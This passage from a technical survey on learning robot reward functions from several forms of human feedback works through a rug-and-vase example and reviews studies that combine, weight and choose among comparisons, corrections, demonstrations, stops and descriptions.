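Restricting feedback to one environment can do more harm than restricting it to one form. If no path in the training room goes near a vase, the robot learns nothing about vases from comparisons, corrections, demonstrations or stop signals, however many the user gives. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this result and illustrate it with 200 random grid layouts. Some layouts narrowed the reward to a small range, while others left most of the uncertainty even when the learner saw every optimal demonstration.

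A state description could fill this gap, since a user can say that vases should stay in one piece even when the room has none, but the study doesn't include this form. It tests a method that first selects environments that reveal something new about the reward, then selects feedback within them. Larian and colleagues generated 50 6-by-6 grids with the same reward and kept 10 for testing. Each of the four forms on its own led to zero regret in the test grids when the grids and feedback were well chosen, but left some regret with the same amount of randomly chosen feedback. A designer who can make only one improvement may therefore gain more from adding a second environment than a second form of feedback.

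## Learning from several forms at once

Suppose the user says that path B is better than path A, later pushes the robot from A onto B, and then tells it to keep the vase standing. With β at 1, the robot can multiply the probabilities of all three pieces of feedback under each reward function:

| Reward function | Comparison | Push | Description | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0, v = 0 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
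| g = 0, v = 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| g = 2, v = 0 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.081 | 0.10 |
| g = 2, v = 10 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.726 | 0.88 |

The probability of the correct reward function rises to 0.88. The probability that the user minds the rug is 0.98, and the probability that they mind the vase is 0.90. If the user had instead said three times that B is better than A, the probability of the correct reward function would have reached only 0.50, because none of the answers would have been about the vase.

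However, three well-chosen comparisons would have done almost as well. If the user says twice that B is better than A and once that A is better than C, the probability of the correct reward function reaches 0.87. So variety helps here mainly because the pieces of feedback concern different things. In practice, the push and the remark are useful because they don't require the robot to choose the right question.

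The figure of 0.88 is also somewhat too high. The comparison and the push both indicate that the user prefers B to A, and the product rule counts them as independent evidence. If the user formed that preference once and expressed it twice, the comparison adds no evidence beyond the push, and the correct reward function should reach only 0.76. The right figure is probably between the two, since expressing a preference twice makes a slip less likely.

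The remark about the vase isn't quite independent either. A user who has just pushed the robot off the rug has little reason to mention the rug again, but the formula still treats the omission as weak evidence that they don't mind the robot being on it, though the effect is tiny here.

Researchers can't multiply probabilities row by row like this with neural networks, so they have tried using the forms of feedback in stages, adding up their losses, averaging separate reward models, and approximating the joint posterior.

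### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Baur and colleagues note that most work on several forms of feedback combines demonstrations with comparisons and uses the demonstrations mainly to get started. Their examples are *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) and *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019).

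Giving demonstrations before comparisons makes sense because an untrained robot might spend its time bumping into walls, and comparing two clips of that would teach it little about rugs or vases. After a few demonstrations, it can produce behaviour worth comparing.

An agent that learns in stages can lose information between them, depending on what it carries over. Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes a staged method for Atari games in which the agent first learns a policy by imitating demonstrations. People then rank trajectories from that policy, and the agent learns a reward from the rankings.

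Suppose the user guides the robot along path B and later says that B is better than A. If the robot learns only from the comparison, its probability that the user minds the vase stays at 0.50. But the user could have guided the robot along path C and didn't. If the robot keeps that evidence by using its posterior after the demonstration as the prior for the comparison, the probability rises to 0.65.

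With exact updating, the robot would reach the same posterior from the same feedback in any order. The order still matters because it affects which comparisons the robot can usefully ask for. Mehta and Losey cite a proof that it is best to collect demonstrations before asking questions, and by default they collect demonstrations, then corrections, then comparisons. Their method doesn't depend on this order, though, and someone teaching a robot may well want to push it after answering a question.

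### One reward model with added losses

Mehta and Losey train one reward model on all three forms by turning each into comparisons. Their idea is that whatever a person shows the robot should score higher than slightly different behaviour. The robot generates these alternatives itself:

ξ′ = ξ + Mλ

Here ξ is the person's trajectory, λ contains random noise for each time step, and the matrix M smooths the noise so that the altered trajectory bends instead of jumping about. The robot then learns from the following pairs:

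- A demonstration is better than altered versions of it.
- A correction is better than the part of the robot's trajectory that it replaced, and better than altered versions of the correction.
- In a ranking, each trajectory is better than those below it. The robot doesn't generate alternatives here, because the best of several poor attempts may still be poor.

Each form of feedback has its own Bradley-Terry loss, and the total loss is the sum of these. The reward model is a neural network, so the designer doesn't need to list features such as "on the rug" beforehand. After every new piece of feedback, the robot retrains three of these networks and averages their scores. It then plans its next trajectory from the learned reward instead of using reinforcement learning by trial and error, which could be slow or dangerous with a person next to the arm.

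This conversion keeps more information than turning a push into one pair. If some of the altered versions of path B hit the vase, the robot can learn to avoid the vase from a push that concerned only the rug. But the person never saw these alternatives and may not think they are worse. If someone's hand shakes while guiding the arm, the method treats the wobbly path as better than nearby paths without the wobble.

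The sum also implicitly weights each form of feedback by the number of pairs drawn from it. A designer who draws 20 pairs from demonstrations for every pair from rankings makes demonstrations count 20 times as much. Mehta and Losey gave the forms equal weight in their experiments, which is a reasonable default but would be a poor choice if, say, the person demonstrated clumsily and ranked carefully.

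The researchers first tested the method with 15 simulated people, who taught a robot arm to carry coffee close to a table or to keep it away from a laptop. Every method received six pieces of feedback. The version with all three forms got two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences, while a version with demonstrations alone got six.

Using all three forms led to lower regret than using any one or two of them (p < 0.05). Each combination used the same number of pieces of feedback, so this is better evidence that variety helps than a test in which each extra form brings extra data. However, the person's time wasn't held constant, since guiding a robot arm through a whole task usually takes longer than ranking two attempts.

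Timing may also explain part of the result. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone, and Mehta and Losey say this is because the simulated person gave all the demonstrations before the robot updated its reward model. But each correction could respond to what the robot had learned so far.

The combined method also had lower regret than the staged Atari method, but that comparison is hard to interpret because six pieces of feedback gave the Atari method too little data for its reinforcement learning. The combined method did about as well as a Bayesian method that knew all the relevant features in advance (p = 0.548 for the difference), which is encouraging because the combined method had to learn the reward without being given those features.

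Mehta and Losey then ran a user study comparing their combined method with imitation learning methods that also accept several forms of feedback. Participants preferred working with the robot that used the combined method, and that robot learned trajectories closer to the intended tasks.

### Separate models, averaged afterwards

A designer can also train a separate reward model on each form of feedback and average the models' predictions. This makes it easy to reuse existing software and add another form later. Metz and colleagues tested this in 2025 with six forms of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and simulated motorway driving.

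The simulated feedback consisted of comparisons, ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of descriptive feedback. For the descriptive feedback, a program grouped similar states and actions into clusters, then either gave the average reward of a cluster or identified the better of two clusters. This feedback is more precise than a state description such as "the vase should be in one piece", which includes no numerical value.

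Each reward model learned from 10,000 pieces of feedback. Among agents trained with a single form of feedback, those trained with the two descriptive forms generally performed best, although demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Other forms matched or beat comparisons across environments.

Descriptive feedback succeeded partly because it was simulated. The program computed each description directly from the true reward and covered the whole range of recorded behaviour with thousands of clusters. No user could describe and rate 10,000 clusters of joint positions, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptive feedback would be hard to collect from people.

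They then combined the six models, either with a plain average or by giving more weight to models whose predictions were more certain. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the combination matched the best single form. On Walker2d, a walking robot, it did no better than the average single form, and sometimes worse. Preliminary experiments suggested that combining only some of the forms would work better than combining all six.

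Averaging can go wrong in the room example. Suppose one model learns from comparisons that g is 2, and assigns v a value of 0 because no comparison concerned the vase. Another learns from descriptions that v is 10, and assigns g a value of 0. The plain average is g = 1 and v = 5. Paths A and B then both have a return of −8, so the robot can't choose between them, even though the comparison model correctly ranked B above A.

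A plain average counts a model's arbitrary guess about the vase as evidence. Bayes' rule avoids this because feedback with no information about the vase leaves the robot's beliefs about it unchanged.

Weighting the models by certainty can help. If each model gets three-quarters of the weight for the object it has learned about, the average becomes g = 1.5 and v = 7.5. Path A then has a return of −9 and path C −15.5, so the robot correctly takes B. But this only works if each model's certainty is low for the object it hasn't learned about. Metz and colleagues measured certainty by how much the predictions of several versions of a model differed, and they suspect that this measure was poorly calibrated. If no training data contain a broken vase, every version might happen to predict no penalty for breaking it.

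In their experiments, learned rewards that correlated strongly with the true reward didn't reliably produce good agents. With a simulated four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the agent performed worse than it could have. With a humanoid, some rewards had low correlations, but agents trained on them were nearly as good as the expert. A designer therefore can't choose weights just by checking how closely each reward model matches the true reward on recorded behaviour, even in a simulation where the true reward is available.

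### One posterior for all forms

MAVRL, the method by Baur and colleagues, comes closest to the calculation in the room. It learns one distribution over rewards and uses a separate probability formula for each form of feedback, so other forms don't have to be converted into comparisons first.

The method repeats these steps:

1. It draws a small batch of each form of feedback.
2. A neural network, the reward encoder, gives every step in the relevant trajectories a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ.
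3. The method samples a reward for each step, R = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
4. A second network estimates Q(s, a), the best return the agent can still get if it takes action a in state s.
5. For each form, the method calculates how probable the feedback would be if these sampled rewards and Q values were correct. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability.
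6. It adds up the losses, together with two further terms, and adjusts the networks to reduce the total.

One of the two additional terms pulls the reward distribution towards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the model stays uncertain where it has no feedback. The other keeps the two networks consistent. For example, if the agent can still get 10 points before a step and 9 after it, the reward for that step should be about 1 (with γ at 1).

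The method needs Q because a demonstration shows which action someone took, and a sensible person takes an action for what it leads to as well as for its immediate reward. These are the probability formulas:

| Form | Probability of the feedback |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The Bradley-Terry formula |
| Demonstration | The product over all steps of exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), where b runs over every possible action |
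| Rating k | F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R), where R is the return |
| Stop at time τ | The probability of no earlier stop, multiplied by h(τ) |

In the formula for ratings, F is the S-shaped logistic function, and the cutpoints ψ mark the boundaries between ratings. The model learns these cutpoints from the data, and they don't have to be evenly spaced, so it can fit someone who readily gives a four but almost never gives a five.

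For stops, the chance that the person intervenes at time τ is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ Σ ρ^(τ−t) Δₜ)

where Δₜ is how much worse the action at time t was than the best one, λ is how strict the person is, and ρ controls how quickly they forget earlier mistakes. Suppose the robot makes a mistake worth 2 points and λ is 0.5. The person stops it immediately with a probability of 63%. If they don't, and ρ is 0.1 as in the experiments, the probability at the next step is only about 10%, unless the robot makes another mistake.

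Baur and colleagues tested only these four forms, so their results don't cover corrections or state descriptions. They expect that a designer could add any other form by writing a probability formula for it. The software allows this, but the formula for a push or a sentence is hard to write because the designer has to guess the person's option set and grounding.

The researchers also say that their method needs no manual balancing of losses, but the balance still depends on the values assumed for β, λ and similar parameters. The additional terms also have weights, which the researchers tuned with an automated search. The search scored each setting by the return its agents earned under the true reward, which isn't available to someone teaching a real robot.

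The encoder samples the noise for each step separately, a simplification that loses some of what exact updating would provide. It can represent uncertainty about both the rug and the vase, but not how the two are related. In the room, a user who says that A is better than C might mind neither object, only the vase, or both, but is unlikely to mind only the rug. If the robot later learns that this user minds the rug, it should raise its probability that the user minds the vase from 0.67 to 0.89. A model that treats the two as independent would leave it at 0.67.

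### Does variety help, or just more feedback?

Pictures of the learned rewards suggest that the forms complement each other. On a small grid with traps, demonstrations gave Baur and colleagues confident estimates of the reward along the expert's route but left much of the rest unknown. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led to high reward estimates for places that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal, and stops marked the areas to avoid. Combining the forms produced a reward close to the true one.

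The researchers ran two tests to see whether this produced better agents. In the first, each form had its own budget. On the grids, for example, a model could get 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. A model that used all four forms received 385 pieces of feedback, while one that used only ratings received 64. In the second test, every model had the same total budget, which was 64 pieces for most tasks and 256 for LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The researchers used an automated search to divide this budget among the forms.

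In the table, 100 is the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 is random behaviour.

| Task | Best single form, own budgets | All four, own budgets | Best single form, same total | Best pair, same total | All four, same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 62.6 | 90.8 | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 65.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with traps | 60.5 | 83.1 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
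| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 99.5 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 69.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 115.6 | 80.4 | 115.7 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

When each form of feedback had its own budget, all four together beat the best single form in four of the six tasks. When the total amount of feedback was the same, the combination never clearly beat the best single form, and on two of the grids it did much worse than comparisons alone. Much of the advantage in the first test therefore seems to come from having more feedback. On the cliff and sparse grids, the scores for all four forms together have a margin of about 12 points either way, so the exact order there is uncertain. On the grid with traps, the margin is only 0.2 points.

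The results for pairs are stronger evidence for combining forms of feedback. Demonstrations with ratings scored 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse one, well above any single form with the same amount of feedback. For a similar task, it might be better to look for two forms that work well together than to collect every form. But the best pair differed between tasks, and the researchers could identify it only because they knew the true reward.

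LunarLander is the clearest case against combining forms of feedback by default. An agent that learned from 32 demonstrations scored 115.6, more than an agent trained on the true reward. When the model also received 1,024 comparisons, 1,024 ratings and 256 stops, the score fell to 80.4. Baur and colleagues suggest that in this task the other forms may have added noise instead of useful information. With the same total budget, the gap was much smaller.

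In a summary for non-specialists, Baur and colleagues write that combining forms "reliably beat using any single type alone". Their results contradict this in both LunarLander tests and, when the total budget is the same, on two of the grids.

A better reward estimate didn't guarantee a better agent here either. The researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, ignoring harmless differences such as potential shaping. On the grid with traps, with the same total budget, the all-four model had the most accurate reward of any combination, but its agent scored only 46.3. A small error next to a trap, for example, can matter more than a larger one elsewhere.

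Baur and colleagues kept the learned rewards fixed and retrained agents in altered environments, with slippery grids, different arm lengths in Acrobot, and stronger gravity and wind in LunarLander. Agents trained on all four forms generally lost less performance than those trained on one form or by copying demonstrations. This fits with the pictures of the learned rewards, because an agent pushed off the expert's route needs to know something about the places the expert never visited.

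All the feedback in these tests came from programs that followed nearly the same formulas as the learning method. Baur and colleagues also tested the model with badly wrong assumptions about how noisy the feedback was. For instance, they generated demonstrations with a β of 0.1, which is close to random behaviour, while the model assumed a β of 10. Performance often fell by more than half, and one model dropped from 95.0 to 9.9 on the sparse grid. Real people probably aren't that noisy, but a designer may not know their β.

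### Pushes with words

The methods described so far treat each piece of feedback separately, but people often give two at once, for example by pushing a robot while saying why. QuickLAP, a method from 2026, learns from physical corrections and language together. It uses a language model to work out which features of the reward a remark concerns, which affects what the robot learns from the push.

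On its own, the hurried shove that lands the robot on path C suggests that the user doesn't mind the vase. But if the user says "stay off the rug" while pushing, the robot can treat the shove as evidence about the rug only. The probability that the user minds the rug then rises from 0.50 to 0.88, as it would after a comparison between A and B, and the probability that the user minds the vase stays at 0.50.

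When the user doesn't mention a feature, the robot concludes only that this push contains no evidence about it. This is more cautious than concluding that the feature doesn't matter to the user, but it also discards evidence from careful pushes. If the user deliberately steered the robot onto path B to avoid both the rug and the vase, but mentioned only the rug, the robot would learn nothing about the vase from that push.

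The product rule also doesn't suit the remark and the push well, because the user chose them together. A robot that multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent would count the user's dislike of the rug twice. It makes more sense for the robot to use the remark to interpret the push, and then update its beliefs once.

### Agents that talk with their users

Users of language-model agents often mix forms of feedback without thinking about it, because everything they type goes into the same text box. The agent has to separate the comparisons, corrections and descriptions in a message before it can learn from them.

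OpenClaw-RL, a system for training agents, distinguishes two signals in a user's reply. An evaluative signal shows whether the agent's last action was good, and a directional signal shows how it should have been different. The reply "No" contains only an evaluative signal, while "No, take path B" also contains a directional one.

A system that reduced "No" and "No, take path B" to the same score of −1 would lose information that can matter a lot. Suppose the robot takes path A and the user says "No", which the robot interprets as a preference for one of the other two paths. With β at 1, the probability that the user minds the rug rises to 0.85, but the probability that they mind the vase falls slightly, to 0.47, because path C is one of the alternatives. If the user says "No, take path B", the probability for the vase rises to 0.64, and the probability of the correct reward function is 0.56,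 compared with 0.41 after "No" alone.

PAHF, a method for personalising agents, lets an agent ask the user a question before it acts and learn from what the user says afterwards. Each kind of feedback helps in cases where the other fails. If a sofa blocks path B and the robot doesn't know whether the user cares more about the rug or the vase, asking first can save the vase, whereas a complaint afterwards would come too late. But if the robot is wrongly confident that the user doesn't mind it crossing the rug, it has no reason to ask. It will cross the rug and can learn of its mistake only from the user's complaint.

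An agent that learns from replies can misread them. Someone who types "thanks" may be satisfied, polite or giving up, and the agent has to guess which. A reply such as "the shop has closed" may state a fact rather than a preference.

### What to do when forms conflict

Sometimes no reward function fits all the feedback well. Suppose the user behind the sofa, who can't see path B, says that A is better than C, and the robot again mistakes this for a choice of A over B. Later, the user walks around the sofa, sees path B, and pushes the robot from A onto B.

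The robot now has one piece of evidence that the user doesn't mind the rug and another that they do. If it multiplies the probabilities, it assigns 0.45 to the user minding the rug and 0.29 to the correct reward function, so it is hardly better off than before any feedback. If it had interpreted the first answer correctly, the probabilities would be 0.81 and 0.77.

The conflict is useful, though, because it can reveal the robot's mistake, whereas a second answer from behind the sofa would only have reinforced it. Metz and colleagues list the chance to correct biases in the data as one reason to use several forms of feedback. This works only if the forms don't share a bias. For example, a user who can't see the vase will leave it out of both their comparisons and their pushes.

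To notice a conflict, the robot has to find the best explanation and also check how well it fits the feedback. In the sofa example, no reward function gives the two pieces of feedback a joint probability above 0.11. With the correct interpretation, the best reward function gives them 0.88. The final probabilities alone don't reveal the conflict, because a probability like 0.45 could result from conflicting evidence or from no evidence.

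A measure of uncertainty can miss the conflict too. Suppose one form of feedback suggests that v is 0 and another suggests that it is 10, each with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 2. Combining them in the standard way gives an estimate of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The robot becomes more certain after combining them, even though neither supports a value of 5. Baur and colleagues report that MAVRL's uncertainty shows where feedback is scarce or contradictory. This would be worth testing with real people, because contradictions don't automatically widen a distribution of this kind.

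For these reasons, it seems wise to record the form of each piece of feedback and to compare what the forms imply before combining them. If each form has its own reward model, comparing the models could be more useful than averaging them. If they disagree about the rug, the designer can look for a cause, such as a wrong option set, an overestimated β, a missing feature or a user who has changed their mind. The right repair depends on the cause. For example, giving less weight to the corrections would help if the user is clumsy, but would make the learned reward less accurate if the comparisons were at fault.

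The robot often doesn't have to resolve the conflict before it acts. Path B avoids both the rug and the vase, so it is a good choice whichever piece of feedback the robot misunderstood. If there is no such path, the robot can ask about the specific disagreement: "You chose path A yesterday, but today you pushed me off it. Do you mind if I walk on the rug?" A stop or a push should take effect immediately, even when it contradicts everything the robot has learned. Pausing usually does little harm, and the robot can work out what the user meant while it stands still.

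## Who chooses the form of feedback

When an agent accepts several forms of feedback, either the agent or the user has to decide which one to use each time. An agent can ask for the form it expects to learn most from. A user may pick the form that best expresses their wishes or the one that is easiest to give, and the agent has to infer which of these reasons led to the choice.

### Expected information gain

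An agent can measure its uncertainty about the reward function by the entropy of its probabilities:

H = −Σ P(r) log₂ P(r)

With four equally likely reward functions, the robot starts at 2 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which the answer will reduce this entropy:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

With β at 1, the gain for comparing A with B is again 0.47 bits, because either answer reduces the entropy to 1.53.

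Jeon and colleagues point out that an agent can compare whole forms of feedback in this way, because the choice formula gives the probability of every answer in every form. Inviting the user to correct path A has a gain of 0.62 bits, while inviting a description has a gain of 0.41 bits if the user can say "keep the vase standing", say "keep off the rug" or make no request.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* explains that this measure favours questions whose answer the robot can't predict but the user can give easily. Comparing path A with itself meets only the first condition. The robot is as unsure of the answer as it is when A is compared with B, but the user would answer at random, so the gain is zero.

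The best form of feedback changes as the robot learns. Suppose the robot asks for a correction and the user pushes it from A onto B. A second correction would then yield 0.50 bits of information, while comparing A with C would yield 0.65, so the robot should switch to a comparison. Further questions eventually yield less, and Bıyık describes a method that stops asking when another question is no longer worthwhile.

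### Counting the user's effort

A correction is the most informative request at the start, but it takes the most effort. Suppose the user sees the paths on a plan of the room and needs 4 seconds to compare two of them, 10 seconds to correct one by redrawing it, or 5 seconds to describe what they want. If they have to watch the robot walk instead, at one step per second, each comparison takes 14 or 16 seconds longer. A correction takes only 2 seconds longer, because the user pushes the robot just before it reaches the rug. A description still takes 5 seconds.

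| Request | Expected gain (bits) | Bits per minute, with a plan | Bits per minute, watching the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare A with B | 0.47 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Compare A with C | 0.55 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Compare B with C | 0.31 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Correct path A | 0.62 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Describe what you want | 0.41 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The times are invented, but the best request clearly depends on the interface. The robot should ask about A and C if there is a plan and ask for a description if there isn't, even though the description has only the fourth-highest gain when effort is ignored.

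Besides taking time, some requests require more concentration or physical effort than others. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a method that multiplies each request's burden on the user by a scale factor to weigh it against the information gained. Someone has to choose that factor, which amounts to deciding how much of the user's effort one bit of information is worth.

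### Experiments with agents that choose

Jeon and colleagues tested an agent that could ask for demonstrations or comparisons on 25-by-25 grids, where the reward depended on the colours of the cells it crossed. Simulated people answered without mistakes, and the agent always calculated which question would leave the fewest candidate rewards and asked that one. Demonstrations ruled out many candidates early but soon added little. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed the set of candidates further.

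On four grids held back for testing, the agent that could use both demonstrations and comparisons had lower regret than one that used only demonstrations, and needed fewer questions than one that used only comparisons. However, the selection rule slightly favored demonstrations, because it judged them by their average result and comparisons by their worst result.

This fits a proof in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) that the robot learns at least as much when demonstrations come first.

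*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent choose among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and good-or-bad ratings of a single trajectory. Before each question, the agent samples possible trajectories and candidate rewards, finds the most informative question of each form, and asks the best one.

The researchers let the agent ask 20 questions in each of four simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to estimate eight numbers and couldn't ask for demonstrations. It used its first 14 to 18 questions to ask for corrections and then switched to comparisons. In the other three, which included landing a spacecraft and arranging pizza toppings, it asked for one demonstration and then mostly for comparisons.

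On average, this agent learned better than agents limited to one form of feedback and than an earlier method that always asks for three demonstrations before any comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, because a second demonstration from that situation mostly repeats the first.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also assigned a cost of 20 to each demonstration, 15 to each correction, 10 to each comparison and 5 to each verdict, and divided each query's gain by the logarithm of its cost. The agent then asked for more verdicts.

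Because of the logarithm, the agent's choice can depend on the units of cost. With these costs, the robot in the room chooses the comparison of A with C over a correction. If every cost doubles, it slightly favors the correction, although the correction's cost is still one and a half times that of the comparison. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid this.

The simulated teacher in these tests always gave the best answer it could find, and the agent used the same β for every form. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend a separate value for each form, because a mistake reverses the meaning of a verdict but may still leave a usable path in a demonstration.

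*Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) continued this work with several ways of representing the reward. The harder version of the pizza task was run with nine combinations of simulated teacher and learner. In eight of them, agents that received only demonstrations did at least as well as agents that chose among forms of feedback. This is partly because the score measured how closely the agent's final attempt matched the teacher's ideal, and a demonstration shows that ideal directly. Callaghan warns against asking only for demonstrations, because the simulation leaves out people's effort and frustration.

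Eleven people then taught agents that chose the form of all ten questions. The agents learned to arrange pizza toppings well, but one got worse at landing the spacecraft as the session went on. The study compared ways of representing the reward and included no agent that used a fixed form of feedback, so it can't show whether people benefit when the agent chooses. The agents also had to pick from 2,200 trajectories prepared in advance, because generating new ones took minutes. When Callaghan repeated the simulations with the same restriction, the agents chose a different mix of forms.

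A user may also ignore a request. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) accounts for this in a method for learning which side effects to avoid. The robot groups similar situations and asks more often about groups where recent feedback differed from its predictions. It chooses a form of feedback based on the information gained from earlier feedback of that form, the effort involved, the chance of a reply and how rarely it has tried the form.

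In four simulated tasks, this robot caused about as little damage as robots using other selection methods, or less. Caution made it slower in a world with vases, where its average cost of reaching the goal was 63, compared with 54 for a robot that knew the true penalties and 36 for one that ignored the vases.

No fixed order of feedback forms was best in every task. Demonstrated actions helped more when they came before corrections in a box-pushing task, but more when they came after corrections in the vase world. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback is accurate and immediate, and that the robot already knows the user's costs and reply rates. They have not yet tested the method with users.

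*Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that questions that are informative for a robot can also seem arbitrary or misleading to people. If the robot asks a user to compare A with C, the user may think it plans to break the vase. *IQA* (2020) found a similar problem in a system that asks users what they meant by a question. People were less satisfied and succeeded less often when the system chose its questions for efficiency alone than when it also considered usability.

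### What the user's choice reveals

A user who can choose the form of feedback may reveal something by that choice. Someone who stops a robot has decided not to correct it, perhaps because every available correction was bad. Jeon and colleagues call this decision a meta-choice and apply their formula to it:

P(channel i | r) = exp(β₀ Uᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ Uⱼ)

Uᵢ is the average return the user would get by giving feedback through channel i, including the effect of their own mistakes. β₀ measures how reliably they pick the better channel. The robot multiplies the probability that the user picks a channel by the usual probability of the feedback within that channel.

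Suppose a sofa blocks path B and the robot sets off on path A. Once the user has decided to step in, they can push the robot onto path C or stop it just before the rug. Stopping it there is worth −8 if the penalty for failing to cross is 6 points. The user stops the robot. As before, a robot that compares stopping only with continuing on path A learns about the rug but not the vase.

A robot that also considers the push learns about the vase. A user who didn't mind a broken vase would have been equally happy with path C, but a user who minded would almost always stop the robot. With β₀ = 1, the probability that the user minds rises to 0.67.

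Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. The simulated user could correct the agent or switch it off, and used the formula to choose between them. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so switching the agent off was best. An agent that considered the user's choice of feedback became more certain that lava was bad than an agent that ignored that choice. In another layout, where a correction was best, the agent that considered the choice learned more about how important the goal was, because the user could have switched it off and didn't.

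Using this evidence also lowered regret in new environments. The advantage grew with β₀ and disappeared when β₀ was 0, meaning the user picked channels at random. This convincingly demonstrates that the choice can contain information, but the simulated users followed the same formula that the agent used to interpret them.

### Habit, convenience and skill

Real users may stop the robot because they are holding the button. If the user in the room stops it every time for this reason, five stops raise the robot's probability that the user minds the vase to 0.97, although the habit has nothing to do with the vase.

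Convenience causes the same error. If getting up to push the robot takes effort worth 3 points, even a user who doesn't mind the vase will stop the robot instead 95% of the time. A robot that accounts for this effort should raise the probability that the user minds the vase only to 0.51. Jeon and colleagues think adding effort to the formula is especially relevant to the choice of channel.

Lack of skill is easier to handle in principle. People who know they are clumsy expect a poor result from pushing, and Uᵢ already includes that result if the robot has the right β for their corrections. A robot that overestimates their skill will infer, when they choose not to push, that they disliked the path a good push would have produced.

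Jeon and colleagues also tested agents with the wrong β₀. When simulated users picked channels at random but the agent assumed they chose carefully, its beliefs were far off and its regret was high. When users chose at least moderately well, errors in β₀ barely distorted the agent's beliefs. The researchers conclude that the agent should ignore the choice of channel if the user seems bad at choosing.

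The experiment didn't include users who always pick the same channel, which is probably more common than picking at random. The robot could look for such users by checking whether their choice varies with the situation. Someone who stops the robot even when a safe push is easy is probably acting out of habit. It therefore seems best to ignore the choice of channel until the user has shown that they choose differently in different situations. The robot also can't learn anything from the choice when it requested that channel, as PAHF does when it asks a question before acting.

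### Which forms do people prefer?

Designers need to know how much effort each form of feedback takes and how reliable it is, but there is little evidence from real users. Fitzgerald and colleagues offer their figures for effort only as an example.

In the small studies by Yang, White and Ghosal and their colleagues, people found comparisons less time-efficient than typed sentences and more demanding than ratings. They made fewer mistakes with comparisons than with demonstrations. None of these studies had the same people compare, correct and describe in the same task, and the sessions were too short to measure how tiring each form becomes in daily use.

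Anand and Saisubramanian cite a study in which users were generally willing to give feedback in more than one form. Until there is better evidence, a reasonable compromise is for the agent to suggest a form and let the user switch. The user can then avoid forms they find tiring and raise a problem the agent hasn't asked about.

### Preferences that form along the way

The calculations above assume that the user has a fixed reward function in mind. Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation*, question this assumption for complex tasks. They draw on a branch of operations research in which people develop their preferences while making a decision. A user who has never had a robot may have no view on whether it should cross the rug.

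In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) distinguish types of features by what a person needs before they can form a preference, and take the names for these types from economics.

| Feature type | What the person needs | Example in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Whether the vase may break |
| Experience | Examples | How close to the user the robot may pass |
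| Credence | An explanation | Whether the robot's wheels may run over a silk rug |

The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they imagined buying. Participants could answer or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Different people often needed different help with the same feature, so a designer can't choose the best form of help for each feature in advance.

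These percentages count any preference people typed in. The researchers didn't check whether those preferences lasted, or how many people would have answered if the system had asked again.

Saracay and colleagues tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated users who needed help developing their preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start. When it had to help users develop those preferences in up to five turns of conversation, they ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% in such conversations in any of three product categories.

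The models asked many questions and showed examples but rarely explained anything. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests asking more questions isn't enough.

In the benchmark, a target item determines all of a simulated user's preferences from the start, and the conversation only uncovers them. The benchmark therefore can't detect an assistant that talks people into wanting something else.

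If preferences do develop during the process, each form of feedback has different weaknesses. A state description requires the user to know what they want and how to say it, so it works best for familiar matters such as the vase. A comparison provides examples, but the user has to answer even if they have no preference yet. An option such as "I can't say yet" would keep the robot from learning from guesses. A correction comes after the user has seen an attempt, which helps them form a view, but they may improve that attempt without considering a very different one.

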